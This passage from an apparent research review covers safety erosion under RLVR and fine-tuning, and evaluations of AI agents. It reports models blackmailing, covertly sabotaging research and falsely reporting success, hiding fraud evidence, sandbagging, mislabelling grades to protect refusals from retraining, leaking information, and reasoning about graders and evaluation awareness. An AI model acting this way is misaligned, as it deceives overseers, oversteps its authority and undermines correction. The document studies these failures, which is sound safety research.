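| s1.1-32B | Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| OpenThinker-32B | Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| RLVR-32B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| RLVR-7B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| CodeR1-7B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | 14.9% |
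| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-Math-7B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| RLVR-Math-7B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | 38.0% |

Three of the six RLVR runs started from models that were not chat models. The erosion explanation doesn't apply to those runs, and two of them had the large improvements that lower the average. The harmful rate rose in all three runs that started from chat models. The rise was negligible for CodeR1 and could be chance for RLVR-7B. The rise for RLVR-32B, from 9.9% to 15.7%, is too large to be chance, although the same model hardly changed on the other four prompt sets.

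So "no change" understates the rise after RLVR. But the average rise in those three runs is about 3 points, roughly a tenth of the 29-point average for the two fine-tuned models.

The more serious problem is that the chat models learned very little from the RLVR runs. RLVR-32B went from 81.6% to 82.2% on a standard mathematics benchmark, and from 13.3% to 16.7% on a 30-question competition, which is one extra correct answer. On the same competition, s1.1 reached 53.3% and OpenThinker 60%. RLVR-7B did slightly worse than its starting model on two of three benchmarks. These models barely changed, so they had little chance to forget their safety training. Two runs did produce large gains in mathematics, but both started from models with no chat training. A test of erosion would need a run that starts from a safe model and produces a large gain, and none of the runs with published mathematics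 scores does both.

Yong and Bach list two self-jailbreaking models as products of reinforcement learning alone, but at most one of them could supply the missing evidence. One, from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, doesn't qualify. According to a footnote, NVIDIA started from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, so imitation came first and may have done all the damage. The other, UniReason, is a 14-billion-parameter model that learned from about 47,000 mathematics problems. It is weak evidence either way, because Yong and Bach give its starting model only as "Qwen3". If that was the finished chat model, UniReason is a counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning leaves refusals intact, but a version with no chat training would have had no safety training to erode.

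Olmo 3 Think, whose safety scores changed little in its later training, remains the better test.

### Why reinforcement learning might forget less

A plausible reason for the difference is that supervised fine-tuning can push a model toward text it would almost never have written, whereas RLVR is "on-policy", meaning that the model learns from its own attempts. Every successful attempt is something the model could already write, so it can improve without changing as much.

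Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, so that they could compare models with equal scores on the new task. The RLVR comparison lacks this control. As the new skill improved, performance on older abilities stayed nearly flat under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new skill was mathematics. The reinforcement learning runs had no penalty for drifting from the original model, so a penalty can't explain the result.

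How far the model had moved on the new task predicted how much it forgot. This distance was measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible outputs. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, regardless of training method, and 71% in language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on outputs from one trained with reinforcement learning, and it forgot no more than its teacher had. In the image experiment, they worked out which correct labels would change the model least, and fine-tuning on those labels beat reinforcement learning. So the damage from imitation depends on how far the examples are from what the model would have written, and another model's long chains of thought tend to be far from what a chat model would write.

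This fits s1.1 well, but Shenfeld and colleagues tested abilities such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions. They didn't test refusal, which may behave differently. Yan and colleagues checked whether KL divergence predicts the rise in harmful answers as models learn mathematics by imitation. The correlation averaged only 0.23 across four models, and in one model it was −0.80, meaning that harmful answers tended to fall as the model moved further from its starting point. Their own measure, based on how neurons involved in refusal shift during training, had an average correlation of 0.65. Neither average is very reliable, because the correlations come from only a handful of checkpoints per model, but the results are a reason not to assume that a method that preserves general knowledge also preserves refusals.

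### Reinforcement learning for search

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can damage safety behavior comes from models that learn to use a search engine. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) rewarded chat models for correct answers to trivia questions, with no reward for safety. They then sent the StrongREJECT requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several forms:

- The plain chat model gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time. (Yong and Bach's lower figures for chat models come from a different grader and prompt.)
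- The same model with a search tool, before any further training, gave them 27.3% of the time.
- After reinforcement learning with an algorithm called PPO, the rate was 36.3%.
- After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm that grades each attempt against its own group, it was 20.0%.

Training didn't cause the first jump, since the weights are the same. Only the changes from 27.3% can be effects of reinforcement learning, and they go in opposite directions. The two trained versions were about equally good at trivia, so extra skill doesn't explain PPO's extra harm. Zhan and colleagues found GRPO less stable and gave it a KL penalty five times as strong, which may be why it did better.

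Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found damage that ordinary tests don't detect. They trained Qwen and Llama chat models to answer questions with a search engine. When given harmful requests in the usual way, the trained Qwen model scored 92.5% on refusal, compared with 91.8% for the original. The Llama scores were similarly close, so this test showed no erosion of safety training.

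They then used a diagnostic prompt that gets the model to search before it can refuse. The original models tended to search for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of the crime. The trained models were much more likely to search for what the user had asked for, and then continue with more harmful searches. Their searches were up to about 69% less safe than the original models' searches. Across checkpoints from 200 steps of training, search safety under the diagnostic prompt fell gradually as accuracy on ordinary questions rose.

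Here GRPO did more damage than PPO, the reverse of what Zhan and colleagues found, so the choice of algorithm evidently doesn't determine how much damage training does. The strength of the penalty, the length of training and the design of the test could all contribute.

Yang and colleagues convincingly explain why search training does this. Queries that mirror the user's words work well for trivia questions, so the reward favors them. When a request is harmful, mirroring it produces a harmful query. Training had moved the models along a direction in their activations that already separated harmful searches from safe ones in the original chat models. When Yang and colleagues penalized movement in that direction, the models searched as safely as the originals and answered questions just as well. Zhan and colleagues instead mixed about 12,000 safety prompts into the trivia training, which reduced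 harmful answers to 0.2% with PPO without lowering accuracy.

Mathematics has no such obvious connection to harmful requests, since a reward for counting multiples of 3 doesn't directly favor doing whatever a user asks. So the search results show that reinforcement learning can erode safety behavior when its reward favors a habit that is harmful elsewhere, but not that RLVR on mathematics erodes it.

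### What the drift bound proves

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also contains a theoretical argument that RLVR should leave safety alone, or nearly so. The argument treats a response as a choice among a finite number of "paths", or ways of going about the answer. For a prompt $x$, path $r$ has a probability $g_x(r)$ of earning the reward and a probability $s_x(r)$ of being safe. RLVR tries to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each path the probability

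$$p^*(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, w_x(r)}{\sum_{r'} p_{\text{ref}}(r' \mid x)\, w_x(r')}, \qquad w_x(r) = e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$$

In other words, training multiplies each path's original probability by a weight that grows with its chance of success, and then rescales so that the total is 1. The change in safety, or drift, then satisfies

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s_x] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[s_x]\right| \le \frac{\left|\text{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}(s_x, w_x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[w_x]}$$

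The covariance on the right measures whether safe paths succeed more often than unsafe ones. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. If unsafe paths succeed more often, safety can fall.

Suppose a model can do a coding task in two ways. It takes the safe path 90% of the time, which passes the tests with probability 0.2. The other 10% of the time it disables a security check, which is unsafe but passes with probability 0.8. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$ for the safe path and $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$ for the unsafe one. Multiplying these by the original probabilities gives about 1.34 and 0.50. The safe path's share therefore falls from 0.90 to 1.34 / (1.34 + 0.50), or about 0.73. The bound is 0.17, exactly equal to the fall.

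That example uses a far stronger penalty than the real runs did. With $\beta = 0.1$, safety in the same example falls to about 0.02. The paper used 0.001 to train the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.0001 for the smaller ones, and at those values the model in the example would almost never take the safe path. The paper also gives a worst-case bound that doesn't depend on the covariance, but here it would allow safety to change by as much as 3, when safety can only range from 0 to 1. If RLVR-32B stayed fairly safe, the penalty can't explain much of that. More likely, the run stopped long before it reached the theoretical optimum, or its mathematics problems offered no unsafe path that earned a higher reward.

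A deeper problem with using the theorem as evidence against erosion is that it rules out erosion of refusals in chat by assumption. Its proof finds the best distribution of paths for each prompt separately, as though the model kept a lookup table with one entry per prompt and training could change one entry without touching the others. For example, a request for help with identity theft never appears in the mathematics training, so no path for that prompt earns a reward. All the weights are therefore equal, and the formula returns the original model's behavior unchanged.

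A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a good solution to a mathematics problem more likely also changes, at least slightly, how the model responds to everything else. The dispute is about whether those changes add up to fewer refusals, and the theorem leaves them out. The theorem's lookup-table assumption also implies that supervised fine-tuning on STEM problems can't affect refusals, but s1.1 is a counterexample. The theorem therefore can't explain the paper's main finding, that the two kinds of training have such different effects. The on-policy account from Shenfeld and colleagues is a better candidate because it is about spillover from one task to others.

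The drift penalty has a similar limitation in practice, because it compares the two models only on training prompts. It can keep a model close to its starting point on mathematics while the model's answers to harmful requests change by an unmeasured amount. The direct test would be to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with RLVR, using no safety data, until it matches s1.1 at competition mathematics, and then measure how often it still refuses harmful requests.

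## Did safety training ever reach models that act as agents?

Erosion can only explain the loss of good behavior that a model once had. Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed people when Anthropic tested them as agents, and they may never have learned how to behave as agents in the first place. Kutasov and colleagues investigated where the blackmail came from, starting with three hypotheses:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding this sort of behavior.
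- The behavior was a bad generalization from other training, such as training for capabilities. This is a version of taught misbehavior.
- Safety training had a coverage gap, so Claude fell back on its pretraining prior.

They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for the misbehavior. Most of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used models for conversation. They argue that an agent that reads it is about to be shut down treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and that it learned from science fiction how AIs in such stories behave.

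Most of their evidence comes from the agentic misalignment test, a group of fictional scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. Their main score averages results from three scenarios, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. It finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test, so its pretraining data couldn't have included the scenarios.

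### What lowered the rate

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on near-copies of the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with the preference model from Claude's RLHF training worked even worse. The researchers suspect that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging what counted as good conduct in these situations.

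In many of those transcripts, the AI ignored the unethical option without explaining why. So the researchers generated new responses under an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and deeply opposed to deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI still behaved well in the new transcripts, but it tended to explain why. Training on them cut misbehavior to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%.

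The most surprising result came from training on ordinary chats in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be able to do without human approval. Claude discusses the tradeoffs but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Three million tokens of such advice worked about as well as the larger set of near-copies, which had 28 times as much text. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior.

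| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good behavior only | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice in chat | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As a last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

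Other experiments targeted the pretraining prior directly. Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, training a base model on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% comes from a different kind of model and covers blackmail alone, so it isn't comparable with Sonnet 4's 22%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure why the stories worked. They believe it was important that the stories modeled good psychological health, but they allow that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

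They also varied the reinforcement learning that teaches Claude to refuse harmful requests. The standard tasks were chats with a short system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or none. The modified tasks kept the same user messages but added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that the model had no use for. Mixing in the modified tasks made scores on the misalignment test improve somewhat faster. The suspected gap was the absence of tools, but this result doesn't show that adding them caused the improvement, because the system prompts changed at the same time. Some of those prompts described situations in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable, and practice at seeing through them could have helped just as much.

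Finally, Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under other names than as Claude, though its rate as Claude was still quite high. Safety training seems to have tied good behavior partly to a character called Claude. Newer models show a hint of the same split, since even Claude Opus 4.5 gives somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe.

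### Does this rule out capability training?

Kutasov and colleagues dismiss the two rival hypotheses mainly on the basis of one reinforcement learning experiment. They took four versions of a small model, three of which had extra training on the constitution, and trained them all further. The benefits of the constitution training lasted, and the version without it improved too. They infer that neither the helpfulness and harmlessness training nor the capability training had caused the blackmail.

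The experiment can't support that conclusion about capability training, because every task in it was a harmlessness task. Kutasov and colleagues chose those tasks because they were the most likely to reduce misbehavior. That was a sensible way to test whether the benefits last, but it doesn't show what happens when a model is rewarded for writing code or completing long jobs with tools. The experiment is somewhat better evidence against the idea that safety training itself had backfired, because that should have made blackmail more common. But it left out helpfulness training, which seems more likely to teach a model to pursue its assigned goal too hard.

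The other results don't settle the matter either, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem. If rewards for finishing difficult coding tasks had taught Claude to pursue its goals by any means available, three million tokens of thoughtful advice against doing that might suppress the habit just as well as they would fill a gap in safety training.

A result that Kutasov and colleagues present only as a baseline is better evidence for a coverage gap. A base model with a little ordinary chat training blackmailed 65% of the time, even though it had gone through no reinforcement learning of its own. A coverage gap predicts this, since a model with no relevant safety training should already behave badly. If capability training were the main source of the misbehavior, the model should have behaved much better at this stage.

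There are two reasons for caution. The chat training used transcripts from one of Anthropic's production reinforcement learning runs, so the model could have picked up some habits by imitating a more fully trained one. The set was so small and generic that this seems unlikely to explain a rate as high as 65%. More importantly, capability training could still have added to the problem in the finished Claude 4. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same test on Claude 4 checkpoints from before and after capability training, or repeat the training without the suspect tasks. Kutasov and colleagues say they normally compare training with and without a suspect task, but they report no such comparisons for capability tasks.

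So a gap in what safety training covered is probably the main reason that Claude 4 blackmailed people, though capability training may also have contributed. It's less clear what the gap was. If Claude had mainly lacked practice as an agent, the near-copies should have helped most, because they showed an AI behaving well in almost exactly the right setting thousands of times. But they barely helped until the transcripts included reasons, and chats with no agent in them worked far better per token.

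Part of the explanation may be that the first set of near-copies contained little that was new to Sonnet 4. The model already behaved well in most such scenarios, and imitating responses it would have given anyway doesn't change a model much. The advice chats were also closer to the test than they look. Kutasov and colleagues began by giving Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests, so the chats it produced covered the right ethical questions in a different setting. Apparently, inexperience with email tools was less of a problem for Claude 4 than not understanding why an AI shouldn't do such things.

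### Refusing in chat, acting with tools

Well before Claude 4, models without reasoning training already complied with more harmful requests as agents than in chat. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful requests in both a chat and a browser version. For example, the chat version might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser version would ask the model to write that email to a particular person using a web browser. Without any jailbreak wording, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the chat requests and 74% of the browser requests. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rates were 8% and 67%.

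Neither of those is a reasoning model. The early reasoning model o1-preview had a much smaller gap, complying with 4% of harmful requests in chat and 13% as a browser agent, and o1-mini went from 5% to 24%. If reasoning training made agents comply with harmful requests, the reasoning models should have the larger gap, although OpenAI may also have improved its safety training between the two generations. Meta's Llama 3.1 complied less often as a browser agent (10%) than in chat (23%).

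An agent's prompt is much longer than a chat prompt because it includes web pages and a record of earlier steps. To test whether length alone was the problem, Kumar and colleagues put about 25,000 tokens of a Wikipedia page in front of the chat requests. Only Gemini became more compliant. The researchers suggest that long inputs might still contribute, and that refusal training probably contained few examples of harmful tasks for agents.

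Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *AgentHarm*, which tested agents that use tools such as search and email. One task was to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of similar requests in chat. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 88.6% and 95.5%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, in which case the gap would be ten tasks for GPT-4o and only three for Claude.

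Newer models still have the problem, though it is hard to measure. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six leading models access to simulated company tools and asked them for things like confidential patient records, often with a jailbreak. It counted the cases in which a model refused in its final message but had already made a forbidden tool call. When the system prompt told models to check that each action was authorized, there were 219 such cases in roughly 4,500 runs, with some from every model. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs in which it refused in words, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

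Some of these cases are probably milder than they sound. The tools returned sensitive data whatever the model asked for, so in most of the simulated companies any lookup counted as forbidden. The model refused after the lookup. About three quarters of the 219 cases involved exactly one forbidden call, as we would expect if the model opened a file, saw what was in it and then declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira think the single call makes these cases hard to explain as exploration. Opening the file is still a privacy violation, but it differs from refusing a request while carrying it out.

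Differences between models are also hard to interpret. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude's better record therefore comes mostly from runs in which it called no tools. That may be a good way to refuse, but it doesn't show that Claude is better at avoiding forbidden calls once it starts using tools.

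In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made the same requests in separate conversations, with and without tools, which avoids the problem of refusals that come too late. They tested five open models with thinking switched off. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (for Cohere's Command R 7B) and 52% (for Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt reduced the rate for every model, from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3 but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3. It looks as though the models had learned the rule but often failed to apply it, because a reminder shouldn't help this much if they had never learned how to behave with tools.

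Gupta and colleagues also looked for a direction in the models' activations that separates harmful chat requests from harmless ones. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available, which is expected if tools make a harmful request look less like the ones in refusal training. But restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, though from a small number of calls. Most of the prevented calls disappeared because the model stopped using tools, and nearly all the remaining calls were unsafe. The direction is also a doubtful measure of refusal in Qwen3 and Gemma, because removing it made those models refuse more often.

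Prompt wording is a confound in all the behavioral results from this experiment. The prompts in the tool condition named specific tools to use, while the chat prompts didn't mention tools. Some of the difference between the conditions may therefore come from the tool prompts sounding more like routine work.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides the best reason not to treat chat and action as separate. The study gave seven small open models a tool for opening web pages, then asked them to help with harmful tasks using a page on the subject. In 33.6% of the cases where a model opened the page, it also refused in writing in the same turn, which resembles the other findings. The study then fine-tuned each model on 80 plain-text refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which contained tool calls.

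In three models, refusals learned through this text-only training carried over to actions. Harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still opened the page for at least 95% of harmless requests. Of the other four models, two stopped using the tool for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one made fewer harmless calls as well as fewer harmful ones. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, and opening a web page is a very mild action, so this is a pilot result.

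This, together with the success of the ethical advice chats, makes it hard to believe a strict version of the coverage gap, in which a model learns nothing about acting until its safety training includes actions. Safety training in chat sometimes transfers to actions very well and sometimes hardly at all, which matters for any general claim about how far alignment generalizes. How well it transfers seems to depend heavily on what the training teaches. A model that has only learned to apologize when it sees certain topics may well call the tool anyway, because it hasn't learned what is wrong with the request, which would give it a reason not to.

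These experiments are also limited evidence about blackmail. In all of them the user asks for something harmful, so the model only has to recognize a bad request, whereas in the blackmail scenario it has to reject its own idea. Models' failures to refuse harmful requests when they have tools make it more plausible that chat training left Claude 4 unprepared to act as an agent, but Claude 4 could have refused every such request and still blackmailed Kyle.

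### What the retrained models still do

Anthropic has used the new methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reached a blackmail rate near zero because Anthropic had trained it on near-copies of the test, but it misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Its low score also depends partly on recognizing the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) mentions an experiment in which suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

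Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mostly small and mid-sized models and can't fully explain why some of the methods work. They don't treat 0% on a handful of scenarios as a guarantee. They also don't expect the methods to prevent reward hacking, so fixing blackmail doesn't show what caused the cheating on coding tasks.

Lynch and colleagues went looking for new failures in Claude and in other companies' models, using simulated workplaces, and found four kinds.

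The most alarming behavior was covert sabotage. In one scenario, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to talk about its own inner states, and its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced a key data file with zeros and reported that the job had finished successfully. No Claude model secretly sabotaged the work, but several interfered openly without permission, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.

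In another scenario, a startup founder has moved company money into his own account and wants help closing the business. DeepSeek V4 altered or created records in ways that could hide the evidence in all 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 13. The newer Claude models mostly avoided this. Opus 4.8 did it in one run and Sonnet 4.6 in none, though Opus 4.6 did it in eight.

Claude did worst when grading other models. Lynch and colleagues showed it transcripts in which a model had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with tasks such as mass surveillance. Claude only had to label whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct label was always "no." When told that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told instead that a "yes" would be penalized, it was wrong 16.7% of the time. For Opus 4.8,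 the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. Stricter definitions and an option to decline made false labels much rarer, but Opus 4.8 still gave them 16.7% of the time when it could decline but had the original definitions.

In the last failure, which was subtler, Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant inside Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Its managers told it to drop the matter, and its attempt to email outside auditors failed. It then gave a nervous junior employee evidence and helped her word a question that would expose the problem. She posted the question in a channel shared with researchers at other AI labs. Models rarely leaked information directly; Claude Opus 4.7 did so most often, in 3 of 20 runs.

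These rates can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until certain models failed. The grading transcripts in particular involved causes that Claude tends to defend. Such a search would probably find failures in any model, so finding new ones is only weak evidence that safety training still has gaps.

The nature of Claude's misbehavior is more informative. In the blackmail test, the model harmed someone to protect itself or its goal. In most of the new Claude cases, it overstepped its authority to stop something it considered wrong, when it could have objected or declined. More training on ethical reasoning might not help with that, and could conceivably make it worse if the model learns to trust its own moral judgment too much. The follow-up can't show whether this has happened, because it included no Claude model from before Anthropic changed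 its safety training.

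## What changes in a model during capability-focused reinforcement learning?

OpenAI has published results from several checkpoints of o3 taken during capability-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Erosion of safety training can't explain changes between these checkpoints, because there was none to erode. A coverage gap can't explain them either, because the lack of safety training was the same throughout.

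### Reasoning about how the test works

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested the checkpoints in scenarios where a model could lie, cheat or deliberately do badly. Over the course of training, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero in tests of engineering ability, so the model hadn't just learned to call everything an alignment test.

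This was part of a broader change involving metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model was given. In one impossible coding task, the late checkpoint reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and catch its workaround. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, a test or real use, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, it might correctly recognize an alignment test but infer that passing requires following a harmful instruction.

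Metagaming rose in engineering tests as well as alignment tests. The model also wrote more about "reward" and more often searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Late in training, it used odd words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be judging it, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed only after reading many transcripts.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether metagaming rose only because later checkpoints wrote more, and so brought up every topic more often. They looked at tests in which the length of the reasoning hardly changed. In one of these, Log Falsification, a model records values that exceed a required threshold and can avoid penalties by faking the log. Metagaming rose steadily while the number of tokens per response stayed about the same, so length can't be the main cause, at least in that test.

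Sandbagging QA, another control, tests whether a model deliberately underperforms on a quiz when it learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. Talk of being evaluated increased a lot over training in this version, but not in a second version where scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. Both versions state that the model is in an evaluation, so the increase seems to be a response to the incentive and not just to the word "evaluation".

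The model did not always behave worse as it reasoned more about graders. The clearest case is a survey test, in which the model privately answers questions that will determine what powers it gets in a later deployment. The model is then asked to send a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will deny the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. During training, the model reasoned more about oversight and considered a growing range of theories about what the test rewarded. The rate at which it took the misaligned action started high, fluctuated, and ended close to where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that misaligned actions did rise in some of their other tests.

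Thinking about the grader helps even an honest model, and this explains what the late checkpoint learned more plausibly than getting away with cheating does. As far as the researchers could tell, successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks, and they found no sign of the model adopting a villainous persona. Suppose a coding task has a vague description, and in 4 of 16 attempts the model considers what hidden tests might check. In those attempts it handles an empty input correctly and passes, while most of the others fail. The update then makes everything in the successful attempts more likely, including the speculation about hidden tests. After enough of these updates, a model could habitually look for the grader without ever having been rewarded for a dishonest solution.

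### From the late checkpoint to the released model

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, so we might expect the released model to metagame and misbehave less. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

The behavior improved, but the reason is unclear. The released model may have learned to keep honest records, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader while still acting on them. Either way, it would behave the same in a test where the grader rewards honesty, but its behavior could be very different if it thinks nobody will check. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are working on ways to tell these possibilities apart.

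In the impossible coding task, metagaming changed little, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In Sandbagging QA it more than doubled, from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Most of the released model's sandbagging therefore appeared after this stretch of capability training. The checkpoints suggest that o3's early training in mathematics and code does not explain most of its sandbagging, though someone who tested only the released model might have blamed that training. We can't tell from the checkpoints which part of the later training was responsible.

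Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, but rarely. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled assistant turns in ChatGPT traffic.

### Whose preference does the model follow?

Metagaming is only a kind of reasoning, so a model could think at length about its grader and then ignore it. A model is reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes both from reward hacking. A model may hack out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without thinking about reward. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes good behavior is rewarded.

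Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the user wants, because a model that pursues the user's goals and a model that pursues the grader's reward then behave the same way. To tell them apart, a tester has to use a task where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

The easiest way to set an instruction against the reward is in the prompt, as *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* does with the same o3 checkpoints. The model gets a simple instruction about what number to output and a hint that a different number earns the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It didn't follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't just copying whatever number it saw. It still followed the hint some of the time when told that doing so would be misaligned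 and unwanted. When warned that a human would review its chain of thought, it sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

Tests like this have a serious weakness. A capable model can see that the conflict between the user and the grader was set up deliberately, and it may side with the user because it thinks this is how to pass. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give an example in which GPT-5.5 did roughly that. Their own prompt-based tests also showed little difference between two o3 checkpoints, which wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42%. So they used synthetic document fine-tuning to change what the model believed before the test began.

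### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

The method, which Højmark and colleagues developed at Apollo Research and OpenAI, works like this:

1. Choose two ways of writing the same code, neither of which is better. For example, Python programmers can build a list with a "for-loop" over several lines or with a one-line "list comprehension".
2. Have a language model write thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts. Half report that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to comprehensions. The other half report that users prefer loops.
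3. Fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on these documents. Fine-tune a second copy on a matching set with the preferences swapped, so that the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks that don't mention any of this, and count how often each one writes comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the grader and the users like. They never show an AI acting on that information, because the model might then just imitate that behavior.

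If $f$ is using comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often a copy uses comprehensions, and the symbols in brackets show what that copy learned. The first term is for the copy that learned that the grader likes comprehensions and users don't, and the second is for the copy that learned the reverse. If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points toward the grader's preference. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users' preferences instead, and near zero for a model whose behavior the documents didn't affect.

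The documents include the other party's preference because of a problem in early experiments. When they described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions might use them to please the user. If it has also learned that users want loops, a desire to please the user can't explain why it writes comprehensions.

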